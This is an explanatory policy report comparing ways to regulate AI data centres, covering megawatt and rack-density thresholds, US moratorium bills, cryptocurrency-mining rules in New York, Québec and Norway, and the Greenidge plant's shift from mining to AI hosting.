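# Regulating AI data centres: controls on hardware, workload, energy, water and siting compared

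## What a data centre contains and where a rule can attach

A data centre is a building, or a room inside one, that houses computers and the equipment that powers, connects and cools them. Industry experts estimated that there were nearly 12,000 worldwide in 2025, though counts vary because there is no standard definition (Scott, *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, 2026). Many do routine work such as storing files, serving web pages and running company software. Since late 2022, AI developers have wanted data centres that are packed with specialised chips and use far more electricity.

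Some lawmakers want to protect electricity customers, water supplies or neighbours, and others want to slow the development of AI itself. As of May 2026, the United States had no binding federal energy standard specifically for private data centres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). State legislatures are considering hundreds of data-centre bills, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Whatever its aim, a legislature has to attach its rule to the machines, the jobs they run, the electricity, the water or the site.

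### From the grid connection to the chip

Electricity reaches a large site at a point of interconnection, the boundary between the utility's network and the owner's. A substation steps the voltage down, and cables and switchgear carry the power through the building. It then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries keep the equipment running during an outage until backup generators start. From there it goes to the racks, which are cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator that hold the servers. Power supplies in the rack convert it again, and regulators on the circuit boards lower the voltage to less than one volt for the chips.

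Each step wastes some of the power. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, put the losses at 2–3% in distribution, 2–4% in the uninterruptible supply, 4–6% in the rack's power supply and 8–12% in the regulators. Compounded, these losses come to roughly 15–23% of the power bound for a chip, not counting the power used for cooling. Lawmakers who write rules in megawatts therefore have to decide where to measure them, because a megawatt at the property line delivers less than a megawatt to the chips.

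The servers contain two main types of processor. Central processing units (CPUs) handle general tasks, mostly one after another. Accelerators, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs), do many calculations in parallel, which suits AI and some other heavy computing. An advanced GPU can draw up to 1,000 watts and a typical data-centre CPU about a quarter of that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026). Switches and fast cables connect the servers, and in an AI cluster this network lets thousands of accelerators work on a single job. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

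Training makes a model from data, and inference runs the finished model to produce answers. Both are workloads, meaning jobs that a machine or a building runs, but they draw power from the grid differently. Mughees and colleagues describe training as thousands of accelerators running near full power for days or months, with drops towards 20–25% of that level within seconds when the chips wait for one another or save their progress. Inference demand varies with users' daily and weekly activity, and an operator generally cannot postpone a request without making someone wait.

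Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Older halls blow chilled air between the racks, while newer AI halls often pipe fluid straight to the chips or submerge whole servers in it. Some sites get rid of the heat in cooling towers, which evaporate water. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Energy demand from AI* (April 2025), servers typically use around 60% of a modern data centre's electricity, storage about 5% and network equipment up to 5%. Cooling ranges from about 7% in an efficient, very large site to over 30% in a less efficient company-owned one. Two ratios measure this overhead, power usage effectiveness (PUE) for electricity and water usage effectiveness (WUE) for water.

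### Who runs the building, and who knows what

At an enterprise site, a company builds a data centre and fills it with its own machines for its own work. In colocation, a landlord owns the building and rents space and power to several tenants, who usually bring their own machines. A cloud provider owns the machines and sells the use of them over the internet to customers who may never learn which building their job ran in. "Hyperscale" describes size and can overlap with any of these. Industry analysts usually use it to mean at least 5,000 servers and more than 100 megawatts (MW).

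These arrangements can also be combined. A cloud provider can rent a hall from a colocation landlord and sell the computing to an AI developer, which sells a service to the public. Several companies and two public or semi-public bodies then each know only part of what goes on inside.

| Party | What it ordinarily knows | What it ordinarily does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Colocation landlord | Power and space that each tenant has contracted for, power each one draws | Which chips the tenant has installed, unless the lease requires a list; the jobs |
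| Cloud provider | Its own machines, who rents them, for how long and how hard they run | The purpose and content of a customer's job, unless the customer discloses it or the provider inspects it |
| Customer | The job, and whether it is training, inference or neither | Often the building, its power supply and its water use |
| Utility | Contracted capacity and metered load at the connection | What lies behind the meter |
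| Permitting authority | Plans, floor area, generators, sometimes expected water use | What the owner installs or runs after approval |

In a single-owner site one company holds all of it, but officials still learn only what they can compel or what the company volunteers.

A recent trade dispute shows that regulators can know where chips are without knowing who uses them. The United States restricts exports of advanced GPUs to certain countries. According to the Congressional Research Service, data centres in third countries bought large numbers of these chips, and AI developers in the restricted countries then reportedly used them remotely through cloud providers. An inspector counting the chips in those data centres would have found them where the paperwork placed them, even though the users were in another country.

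### How large the buildings are

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026. The 2024 figure, 415 TWh, was about 1.5% of world consumption. The agency then expected data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030. By November, it expected 1,000 TWh in its *World Energy Outlook*, with AI-optimised facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

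Nobody measures AI's share of data-centre electricity directly, and estimates depend on what they include. One method counts servers with GPUs or similar chips, wherever they are located. These servers used about 15% of all data-centre electricity in 2024, according to IEA figures given in *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026). Another method counts all the electricity used in AI-focused buildings, including by cooling and ordinary servers. Jones (2026), in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, reports a projection that consumption in these buildings will triple to 465 TWh by 2030. That implies about 155 TWh in 2025, nearly a third of all data-centre electricity.

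The difference in years explains only part of that gap. The IEA found that AI-focused sites used 50% more in 2025 than in 2024, which implies that they used roughly 100 TWh in 2024, a quarter of that year's total. The agency's data therefore support both 15% and 25% for 2024, and the rest of the disagreement probably comes from differing definitions. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body for the power industry, had estimated 10–20% in 2024. According to the IEA, as cited in *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), estimates vary because AI tasks are becoming harder to separate from other tasks and data on the energy that each workload uses are scarce. The agency used AI server shipments and satellite images for its November outlook, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*.

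Capacity is easier to estimate from outside. The world's data centres could draw about 120 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) in late 2026, as TechRadar reported in *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. The IEA tracked 93 purpose-built AI sites, with an inferred combined capacity of 17 GW in September 2026 and about 50 GW once their owners finish building. That averages about 180 MW per site now and 540 MW on completion. Scott gives 5–10 MW for an average enterprise data centre and 40 MW for the average US data centre of 2025. Some US projects have passed 1 GW. A constant draw of 100 MW equals the consumption of about 80,000 average US households.

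The contrast is sharper inside the hall. Rack density is the electrical power, in kilowatts, delivered to one rack. Scott's smallest class of data centre has ten or fewer racks and is rated at 100–150 kW, which implies 10–15 kW per rack, cooling included, if there are ten. Mughees and colleagues report in an October 2026 review that Nvidia's recent AI rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, draws 190–230 kW. The IEA found that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and expects it to quadruple again by 2027, when a single rack could peak at the demand of 65 households. Such a rack can weigh more than a pick-up truck, and an operator could hardly install one in an old server room, though older and smaller accelerators fit in far more places.

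### Aim, trigger and proxy

A rule on hardware attaches to the chips and can govern their number, their power or who may buy them. US export controls are hardware rules. A rule on workload attaches to the computing job, and some bills before Congress are partly based on the share of a site's computing that serves AI. A rule on electricity can govern where the power comes from, how efficiently the building uses it or the terms on which it connects to the grid. Many states now apply special terms to "large loads", which are grid customers above a set size; in Utah the threshold is 100 MW. A rule on water attaches to what the site takes or evaporates for cooling. A rule on siting attaches to the land through zoning, permits or a moratorium, which is a temporary stop on permits or construction.

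A rule's aim is the result it is meant to produce, and its trigger is the fact that brings a facility under it. The trigger can have little to do with the aim. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill in the 119th Congress, would pause construction until Congress has passed laws on the release of AI products and on AI's effects on workers, among other things. Its aim concerns software and jobs, but its size threshold is a rated capacity or peak load above 20 MW. In state bills on large loads, many of which never mention data centres, the trigger is heavy demand on the grid, which is closely related to the cost the bills are meant to control.

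When a rule's target is hard to observe, lawmakers use a proxy that is easier to measure. Their favourite proxy for AI is megawatts, because the power supply caps how many chips a building can run. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) also describes how AI clusters need more electricity in less space and give off more heat than conventional computing. But 20 MW can power about 90 to 105 of the newest AI racks before any cooling, or well over a thousand ordinary racks, so an official cannot tell from the megawatts alone which kind a building contains.

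The bills also disagree on the size threshold and how to measure it. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026 sets it at 50 MW of rated capacity or peak load, while the RECLAIM Act sets it at 100 MW of contracted peak demand. The Congressional Research Service interprets the variation as a sign that traditional and AI data centres may be hard to distinguish in law. The choice of measure matters as much as the number because developers often request a larger grid connection than they need at first and fill the building gradually. A site with a 100 MW contract and 40 MW of machines would meet a 100 MW threshold for contracted demand on its first day, but might not meet a 50 MW threshold for measured load for years.

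A proxy can also become less accurate over time. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, so a threshold fixed in megawatts allows more AI output each year, even if nobody tries to evade it.

### Four tests for a rule

Rules as different as a chip control and a zoning ordinance need a common basis for comparison. Four tests provide one.

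Rules differ in what the regulator must observe and when. A planning officer can check floor area on the drawings before construction starts. A utility can measure the load once the site is running. Finding out what job a machine is doing requires access to the machine or its records, and the job may change within the hour. Even electricity data can be hard to get. The US Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, approached 50 facilities for a pilot study and received nine responses, according to its 2021 report. In 2024 it tried to survey cryptocurrency mines on an emergency basis. A trade association and a mining company sued, a federal court issued a temporary restraining order, and the agency agreed to stop and to destroy the data it had collected.

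A rule can be over-inclusive, catching facilities it was not aimed at, or under-inclusive, missing facilities it was meant to cover. Cryptocurrency mines have the same rows of racks, heavy electrical gear and cooling as data centres, so a rule aimed at AI but triggered only by megawatts would catch large mines and miss a 15 MW hall full of GPUs. A trigger based on AI use avoids that problem but can still misclassify facilities, because operators can run AI and other work on the same machines.

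Some rules are easier to avoid than others. An owner might divide a campus between two companies so that each falls under the threshold, which would take some legal work and a second grid connection. A developer who rents computing can move a job to another country and pay little more than the rent there. An owner cannot move a substation or cooling plant that is already built, so rules on sites and connections constrain existing buildings more than new projects, whose owners can still choose another county.

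Displacement occurs when a rule moves construction, or an environmental burden, to another place or resource. For example, one equipment vendor claims that water-cooled systems can use as little as half the electricity of air-cooled ones, so an owner who switches to air cooling to save water may need more power. Delay can also displace a burden. Many US developers who face slow grid connections now plan gas generators on their own land, and the IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas supply requires 30–70% more generating capacity than the site's demand. A connection rule that lengthened the wait would give more developers a reason to do the same, and the neighbours would be exposed to the exhaust.

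## Shared equipment and the claim that AI use cannot be singled out

Lawmakers concerned about AI could regulate AI data centres by name instead of through proxies. A common reply is that nobody can say which data centres those are. At a workshop in November 2024, Peter de Bock of the US Department of Energy remarked that even the term "data center" lacks a clear definition, according to the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025). Two years later Bill Roege, who leads a lake-protection group in upstate New York, made the same complaint to residents worried about a planned AI site, telling them "We need to be more specific", according to *What an AI project at Dresden could mean for Seneca Lake* (2026).

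The argument against AI-specific rules has four premises:

1. The same machines do AI, scientific computing, graphics and business jobs.
2. The mix of jobs changes by the hour and by the tenant.
3. The authority that applies the rule sees a building, and cannot see the jobs inside it.
4. Officials grant permits before the owner has settled the use.

If all four hold, a rule keyed to AI catches facilities that do other work and misses some that do AI.

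The claim that AI use cannot be singled out depends on both shared machines and hidden jobs. An inspector could simply count the accelerators if they ran nothing but AI, and sharing would hardly matter if officials could read the job records. The mix of jobs also changes, so a single inspection soon goes out of date, and permits come too early for an official to settle the question in advance.

### The same chips do different work

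Engineers designed the first GPUs to draw images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once. Training a neural network takes similar arithmetic, and so does simulating weather or protein folding. Meta trained a language model on H100 chips, and a university could run a climate simulation on the same type of chip.

Companies that rent out the chips advertise this range of uses. Hyperscale Data, whose 30 MW facility earns most of its revenue from cryptocurrency mining and colocation, planned to open an on-demand cloud in the first half of 2026 with Nvidia's H100, B200 and B300 chips. It would rent them for AI training, inference and high-performance computing (such as large simulations), according to the investor news page *Hyperscale Data Shifts Focus to AI Compute Services from Crypto Mining*, published by Value the Markets.

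The same chip can run AI and other workloads, but a company that buys thousands of top accelerators and a fast network to connect them seldom wants them for routine tasks such as payroll. US export controls already separate AI chips from other chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a similar distinction to decide which data centres an AI treaty's inspectors could ignore. Inspections based on that distinction would still be too broad, covering university supercomputers and film studios that render animation.

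### Jobs that move

In a cloud data centre, software divides a physical server into virtual machines, each of which looks to its renter like a separate computer. When one renter stops, the software reassigns the capacity, sometimes within minutes. The same accelerator can train one customer's model in the morning and render another's film in the afternoon. Use changes more slowly in colocation centres, but a landlord can replace a bank with an AI company in the same hall without altering the outside of the building.

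Providers run different workloads on the same machines because idle machines cost money. Ricardo Bianchini of Microsoft Azure told the National Academies workshop that virtualisation and cloud computing had helped reduce data centres' energy demand in the past. A rule that made operators keep AI and other work on separate machines would make the facilities easier to classify but would lose some of that energy saving.

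Some computing jobs are easier to move between sites than others. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, rates the portability of training as low, of inference as medium and of batch analytics as high. These are relative judgements, not measurements. Training is hard to move because the accelerators working on one model exchange results constantly and must share a fast network. An operator can copy an inference service to several sites, but wants each copy near its users. Batch analytics, such as a retailer's overnight processing of its sales records, can wait or run wherever power is cheap.

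Other specialists would change some of these ratings. Andrew Chien of the University of Chicago told the workshop that users now accept longer waits, which gives operators more choice about where to run inference. Bianchini and de Bock, however, still expected inference data centres to stay fairly near their customers. Scher and Thiergart expect better distributed training methods to let many data centres act as one, so several sites with about 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together.

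Cruzes describes a company that has built its job around one cluster and would lose performance by moving it, whereas Scher and Thiergart describe a state that means to break an agreement and plans from the start to scatter the work. Without restrictions, Scher and Thiergart too expect large runs to stay in a few large data centres. The premise about a changing mix therefore fits an ordinary cloud hall well but a large training campus poorly, unless a ban gives the campus's owner a reason to hide.

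A local rule would also probably drive away the lightest computing jobs first, even if the county wanted to be rid of AI's heaviest load. Batch work and some inference could leave almost at once, but a training cluster would stay until its owner had built another one elsewhere.

### What officials know, and when

A New York study offers good evidence that officials can identify a computing facility without knowing what its computers are doing. A 2022 law required the state's environmental department to study "proof-of-work" cryptocurrency mining, in which computers compete to solve puzzles for new coins. The department found 11 mining operations with relevant public information but could not establish whether they used proof-of-work, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025), a law firm's summary of the draft study. Assuming that all of them did, and that all ran at full capacity,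 it estimated their emissions at three million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The department lacked the facts because mining operations did not have to report their electrical demand.

Norway created such a duty. Computing's *Norway mulls datacentre licencing in bid to kick out cryptomining* reported that ministers had proposed requiring data centres to disclose their owners, managers and services. Sofie Marhaug, a Red Party member of parliament, said her side had asked before how much electricity went to cryptocurrency mining and that the amount had been hard to identify. This time the digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, could answer. Nine of the 106 registered centres had declared that they mined, wholly or in part, and about 183 MW of their contracted power was for mining. That was around 20% of the contracted power of all registered centres in operation, according to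 Digi.no's *Strøm nok til hele Stavanger går med til å lage kryptovaluta*.

Rystad Energy's *Norway Hits the Brakes on Its Data Center Boom* found six operating mining centres with about 0.2 GW between them, which nearly matches the power figure above. The register's count of nine may be higher because it includes centres that mine with only part of their power, or because the two counts come from different dates. For a government that wants to save electricity, the power figure matters more than the number of buildings.

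A register's usefulness depends on how complete and accurate its entries are. Norwegian authorities do not know whether every company that should have registered has done so, according to the Teknisk Ukeblad commentary *Regjeringen Heiagjeng må komme med kraftigere datasenter-politikk*. An operator could also describe its services falsely.

Scher and Thiergart think that checking a site's use from outside, for instance by watching its power draw, would probably be difficult, though perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code. They also argue that physical inspection can often replace technical tools that do not yet exist. But they assume that the cheat is a well-resourced state, whereas a county or national regulator usually faces a company with auditors, employees who may talk and a licence to lose. A method that would fail against a hostile government may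 still work against such a company.

Officials who grant permits often do not know what a site's computers are used for, because their own rules do not depend on it. The North Dakota Department of Environmental Quality drafted an air permit for a site in Williams County belonging to a subsidiary of NYDIG, a bitcoin company. The draft, *Air Pollution Control Permit to Construct* (2026), classes the source as "Electrical Power Generation and Data Processing, Hosting, and Related Services." A bitcoin mine, a web host and an AI hall would all fit that description. The regulator has little reason to be more exact, because the emissions come from the generators, and a generator under the same load burns the same fuel whatever the computers are doing.

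### Where the argument is weak

The largest AI campuses do not mix AI with other computing in the same halls. Cruzes describes AI facilities as fundamentally different from traditional ones, because air cooling alone is not enough once racks exceed roughly 20–30 kW and owners then have to install liquid cooling. An official can see much of this on the drawings. The purpose-built AI sites that the IEA tracks hold roughly a seventh of the world's data-centre capacity, and a rule limited to such sites would seldom have to deal with shared machines.

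Such a rule would miss the AI work in ordinary cloud halls. It would also reveal little about what an AI campus does, since the same cluster can train a model one month and serve users the next, which matters for any rule aimed at training alone. Bianchini warned the workshop against concentrating on training because he expected it to need much less infrastructure than inference.

Cloud providers already record which types of machine their customers rent and for how long, because they bill on that basis. A legislature could require them to give the authority these records, which contain information it cannot get by looking at a data centre from outside. Six Norwegian members of parliament proposed a step in this direction. Their proposal, set out in Stortinget's *Innst. 140 S (2025–2026)*, was a licensing system whose criteria included openness about a data centre's owners and customers.

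Billing records show how many hours customers used, but not what for. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an operator could log what its chips do, let inspectors check parts of the log, and then show that too few unexplained hours remain for a forbidden job. For example, a site with 10,000 accelerators provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 90% of them, 720,000 remain, which is too few for a run that needs a million. The operator could still have done a run that needs half a million, or part of a run spread over several providers. This method works best against very large jobs, which are the least likely to run in a mixed hall.

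Most rules do not need to separate AI from other computing perfectly. The harm from a misclassification depends on the burden the rule imposes. Norway's register covers all kinds of data centres, including many that have nothing to do with mining or AI, and those centres only have to do some paperwork. If a rule cut off the power instead, a laboratory wrongly classed as an AI company could lose its work. The shared-equipment argument is therefore strong against bans and steep charges that depend on a narrow definition of AI, but weak against reporting duties.

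Another disagreement is over whether grids should rank data centres by the work they do. Adam Wierman of the California Institute of Technology told the workshop that some European grids were experimenting with giving connections first to data centres whose work they ranked higher. He thought the idea was worth considering, though enforcement could be challenging. Chien accepted that hospitals should come first, but doubted that ranking commercial uses would suit a country with open-market principles, a doubt that would apply even if officials could reliably identify what each accelerator was running.

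### Mining rules in New York, Québec and Norway

Governments have already tried to single out one kind of computing, proof-of-work cryptocurrency mining. It is easier to recognise than AI because most miners use chips that can do only that one calculation. (Ethereum miners used GPUs until Ethereum abandoned proof-of-work in September 2022.) An inspector who finds a hall full of mining chips can tell what it is used for without seeing job records. If officials had trouble enforcing a rule on mining, that would count heavily against a similar rule for AI, while success would be weaker evidence that an AI rule could work.

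For two years from 22 November 2022, New York law barred the state from granting a new air permit to a power plant that burned carbon-based fuel and supplied electricity to a proof-of-work mine "behind the meter", meaning on the customer's side of the utility's meter. The state could still renew an existing permit unless the renewal would let the mine use more electricity (*N.Y. Envtl. Conserv. Law § 19-0331*, 2022).

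Two of the three conditions concerned fuel and wiring, which officials can check, and the third concerned computing. The public broadcaster BTPM (2022) reported Governor Kathy Hochul as saying that the law banned only energy-draining processes that rely on fossil fuels, not the bitcoin industry. Cryptocurrency advocates complained that the state had singled them out, according to Associated Press' *NY gov signs novel law that limits cryptomining, for now*. Their complaint had some merit, because the law did not closely match its climate aim. It did not cover a mine that bought all its power from the grid, and it would not have covered an AI data centre with its own gas turbines, though the turbines would emit as much powering AI as powering a mine.

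The law changed little in practice. City & State (2022) noted, while the bill awaited the governor's signature, that existing mines could continue. According to Earthjustice's *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024), the department had to produce its study by 22 November 2023 but had not done so a month before the moratorium expired. It published a draft in May 2025, six months after the moratorium ended. Reinvent Albany (2025) recorded that environmental groups were still pressing for a final version that October.

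New York's climate act did more than its mining law to constrain the state's best-known mine, run by Greenidge Generation. The company has a gas-fired power plant at Dresden, on Seneca Lake, and mines bitcoin with some of the electricity. In June 2022, before the mining law existed, the environmental department refused to renew the plant's air permit, citing the climate act, which limits greenhouse gas emissions whatever their source. A court vacated the refusal but accepted that the department had authority under the act, and Greenidge appealed. The two sides settled in November 2025, when Greenidge accepted emissions limits and reporting requirements as conditions of its new permit, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Greenidge Generation LLC v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation*. Those conditions apply to the plant itself, so they would still apply if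 its electricity went to AI servers.

In 2019 Québec's energy regulator created a separate category of electricity customer for blockchain computing, including cryptocurrency mining, so that the public utility could ration and price that use separately from other industry. A utility that doubts a customer's declared use can inspect the machines. This works for mining chips, but it would show much less about how a hall of GPUs is being used.

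In Norway the main obstacle to banning cryptocurrency mining was legal. In 2022 the Labour and Centre parties rejected a ban, saying it was problematic in principle to discriminate between data centres by a politically defined social benefit. Two years later Labour ministers announced that they wanted to close the door on mining, but their bill only required registration, and opponents accused them of misleading the public. Tung replied that the state could not ban individual industries. According to NRK's *Kritikk mot regjeringa for misvisande informasjon om kryptoforbod*, Fredrik Syversen of the trade association IKT-Norge added that denying electricity to a lawful activity would breach the European Economic Area agreement, which binds Norway to the EU's single market.

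All but one member of a committee in the Stortinget, Norway's parliament, nevertheless wanted the government to study a ban. The government replied that it had to be possible to confine any scheme to cryptocurrency mining, and that something milder than a total ban would fit its European obligations more easily. Rasmussen (2025) reported that in June 2025 the government said it might impose a temporary ban on new mining centres that autumn, because mining uses a great deal of power and brings few jobs. A government strategy published in October 2025 still described the ban as under investigation, and confined it to centres that "mainly" mine.

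The word "mainly" brings back the problem of mixed use even for single-purpose chips, because somebody has to decide whether it refers to power, floor space or revenue, and over what period. The choice matters for a company like Greenidge, which was not mainly a miner in 2025 on a revenue test. Mining brought in $15.2 million, about a quarter of the total, compared with $22.2 million from selling power and generating capacity and $21.5 million from data-centre hosting, according to The Energy Mag's *Greenidge Generation Reports 2025 Preliminary Results*.

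Norway's temporary ban probably never took effect, though reports conflict. TechRadar's *We want data centers in Norway* (November 2026) treats it as already in force. Teknisk Ukeblad reported earlier that year that no ban was in place, and Rystad Energy describes the exclusion of new mines as part of a future licensing scheme.

The Norwegian government's licensing scheme, announced on 9 November 2026, covers all data centres and sorts them by purpose. It will favour those that serve defence, health and other critical services, and will restrict the land and electricity available to global cloud companies and cryptocurrency firms, according to Reuters' *Norway reins in data centre industry amid AI boom* (2026). It starts on 1 August 2027, and existing centres must apply too, as tv3.lt's *Norvegija nebenori bet kokių duomenų centrų* reported. The restrictions on cryptocurrency firms should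 be fairly easy to apply. A cloud company's building is harder to classify, because a hospital and a chatbot developer may be renting machines in the same hall. Officials will have to ask for customer lists or classify the building by its owner, and the second method may place the hospital's records in a restricted building.

### When a mine becomes an AI site

Sites that move from cryptocurrency mining to AI hosting show how firmly a permit fixes what a site is used for. According to Columbia Law School, the state had permitted Greenidge's plant as a "peaker", a plant for times of high demand, and the company then increased its output to power a mine. In July 2026 Greenidge renamed itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power and announced in a press release that it had moved away from mining towards sites for AI and high-performance computing (Vulcan Infrastructure and Power, 2026).

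The company planned the change because Bitcoin mining was losing money. *Dresden power plant could shift from Bitcoin mining to AI data centers* (Mantius, 2026) reports that mining one bitcoin cost the company 171.5% of the coin's value in the first half of 2026, up from 71.4% a year earlier. Access to the New York grid attracted the new investors. The company had applied to draw a total of 260 MW and held approval for 60 MW. If the plan succeeds, the site will change from a net seller of electricity to a net buyer.

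That same month Hochul paused permits for data centres of 50 MW or more until the state had completed a study. Her order covers applications for "construction or expansion", so it may not cover a company that replaces mining machines with AI servers. *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026) reports that the environmental department would not say whether the order applied to the Dresden site, and that the department said it had received no application about a change of use.

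By November the company's plans had shrunk to a possible 14 MW AI facility in modular units that would replace existing equipment. It had no binding construction commitments and still needed customers, financing and approvals. The new facility alone would be well below the 50 MW threshold, but the existing mine has a capacity of 107 MW, so whether the threshold is met depends on whether the state measures the new equipment or the whole site.

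Vulcan's conversion confirms that a permit does not fix the use, but it also weakens the idea that a change of use escapes notice. The company changed its name, issued press releases and described its designs in a quarterly report. Its mining machines cannot do the new work, so it has to buy and install others. A state could require notice, or a new permit, before an operator replaced one kind of machine with another. A cloud provider that rented the same GPUs to a new customer would leave no such evidence.

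Mining and AI have the grid connection in common. Greenidge built a 44 MW mine on part of a property in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and handed the mine to NYDIG in 2023 to settle debts. In December 2024 it sold other land there to a data-centre operator, Data Journey, for $12.1 million, and said the site had access to 60 MW, according to The Energy Mag's *Greenidge Sells South Carolina Land and Power Rights* (2025). Greenidge also kept an 8% interest in the profits from Data Journey's plans. Lisa Perfetto, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, told Misdary that there was not much difference between running a data centre and mining digital currency. She is largely right from the perspective of a neighbour worried about emissions or a utility planning its lines.

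Norway's experience shows a problem with rules that name only one use. Rystad Energy reports that some cryptocurrency miners there are already converting their sites to AI. In one Norwegian electricity price area, data-centre power use fell from late 2025 after a large site stopped mining to prepare for its conversion, and it is now rising again. Under a ban on mining alone, that closure would have looked like a success even though the same grid connection was then used for another customer. The new licences will at least cover both uses.

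## Rules written on hardware

Officials can inspect the machines in a data centre even when they cannot see the computing jobs those machines run. Lawmakers can therefore regulate the speed or number of chips, or the heavy wiring and liquid cooling that dense racks of accelerators need.

### The definition in the moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, proposes a pause on building and upgrading AI data centres, so he has to define them. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, uses the same definition in the House version. A site can qualify in two ways:

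- Use test: its operators develop or run AI models on it "at scale".
- Equipment test: its rated capacity or peak load is above 20 MW, and it also either can deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack or has cooling that brings liquid to individual components (or submerges them).

Meeting either test is enough. The use test has no minimum size in megawatts. Its only lower limit is "at scale", which Sanders neither defines nor tells an agency to define. The equipment test depends on facts an engineer can read from drawings.

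The tests also apply at different times. The use test is in the present tense, so read literally it doesn't cover a site that hasn't been built. The equipment test covers what a site is "designed or equipped" to do, so officials could apply it before construction starts. Unless a court took "used" to include intended use, the equipment test would decide most new projects, and the use test would matter mainly when owners wanted to upgrade working sites.

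Sanders also counts adjacent or connected buildings as one site if the same company, or companies under common control, own or operate them. An owner therefore could not get below 20 MW by giving half a campus to a subsidiary, though officials would measure two unrelated neighbours separately. A building with several occupants counts the same as a building with one.

The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, question operators in writing, carry out inspections and make future permits conditional on compliance. These powers would help officials apply the use test by letting them demand records they lack, but officials would still need a reason to suspect a particular site.

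### Five sites under the two tests

| Site | Use test | Equipment test |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid-cooled university supercomputer | Qualifies only if the university develops or runs AI models on it "at scale" | Qualifies if it is above 20 MW, whatever its work |
| 25 MW bank site | Qualifies only if the bank's own AI, such as fraud detection, is "at scale" | Qualifies if one rack can receive 20 kW or has liquid cooling |
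| 15 MW AI site | Qualifies if the work is "at scale" | Too small |
| 30 MW air-cooled inference site, 18 kW a rack | Almost certainly qualifies | Does not qualify, unless the wiring can deliver 20 kW to a rack |
| Colocation hall with one AI tenant | The tenant's part qualifies if its work is "at scale"; the rest is unclear | Depends on the whole building's size and its densest rack |

The bill's definition of an AI data centre clearly covers too much in the case of supercomputers. It would include a university's 25 MW liquid-cooled machine even if the machine ran only climate simulations. The university could not upgrade that machine during the pause, though it could still upgrade a 10 MW one.

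With ordinary racks of 10–15 kW, the bank's site does not meet the equipment test, even though it exceeds 20 MW. But the threshold is for power to "a single server rack", so read literally, the rule would cover the whole site if the bank installed one dense rack for its analysts. A court might reject that reading, but the bank's lawyers would have to advise on it before anyone ordered the rack.

The 15 MW site could power roughly 65 to 79 of Nvidia's newest AI racks, not counting power for cooling. Its purpose would be obvious, but officials could stop its owner from building it only if they applied the use test to a building not yet in use and also decided that 15 MW was "at scale".

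The equipment test misses the 30 MW inference site, even though it is larger. If cooling and losses took a tenth of its power, the rest would supply 1,500 racks at 18 kW each. With twelve 1,000-watt accelerators in each rack, leaving 6 kW for the other server parts, the site would hold 18,000 accelerators, more than Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. The threshold applies to the power that the site can deliver to each rack, so the owner would qualify if the circuits could supply 22 kW per rack, even if the racks drew only 18 kW.

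Sanders defines an AI data centre as all the buildings and equipment "that" meet the conditions. In a colocation hall, where several tenants share a building, officials could read this as covering only the AI tenant's racks or the whole building. On the second reading, a hospital renting the next room could not expand there because of the AI tenant.

In all five cases, someone may have to decide what "at scale" means. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from this kind of control. Sanders relies on the undefined phrase "at scale" to exclude small-scale computing, and his equipment test does not exclude non-AI work.

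### A higher rack threshold

Raising the 20 kW figure so that fewer ordinary sites qualify would, on its own, change little today. Racks denser than roughly 20–30 kW usually have liquid cooling already, which satisfies the equipment test whatever the rack figure. If Congress changed 20 kW to 100 kW, the sites that dropped out would be larger than 20 MW, cooled by air and fitted with racks of roughly 20–30 kW. Some would be company data centres with a few dense cabinets, and others would be halls running AI on older accelerators, but the university supercomputer would still qualify.

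The power threshold would matter much more if Congress also removed the liquid-cooling alternative. A threshold of 100 kW a rack would then cover a hall of Nvidia's newest racks, which draw about twice that, but not a liquid-cooled scientific machine at 60 kW a rack.

By late 2029 the choice between a 20 kW and a 100 kW threshold could matter more. AI servers are becoming denser so quickly that new AI halls should remain far above both. Ordinary servers may also become denser, though more slowly, and a single dense cabinet would bring a large company site under a 20 kW rule. A 100 kW rule would avoid this problem but would miss AI work on accelerators bought in the early 2020s, some of which will probably still be running inference in less dense racks. Regulators would have to identify those halls through the use test.

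Sastry and colleagues advise governments to regularly review which technologies they control. Changing the 20 kW or 20 MW figures in Sanders's bill would require a new act of Congress.

### Export thresholds on chips

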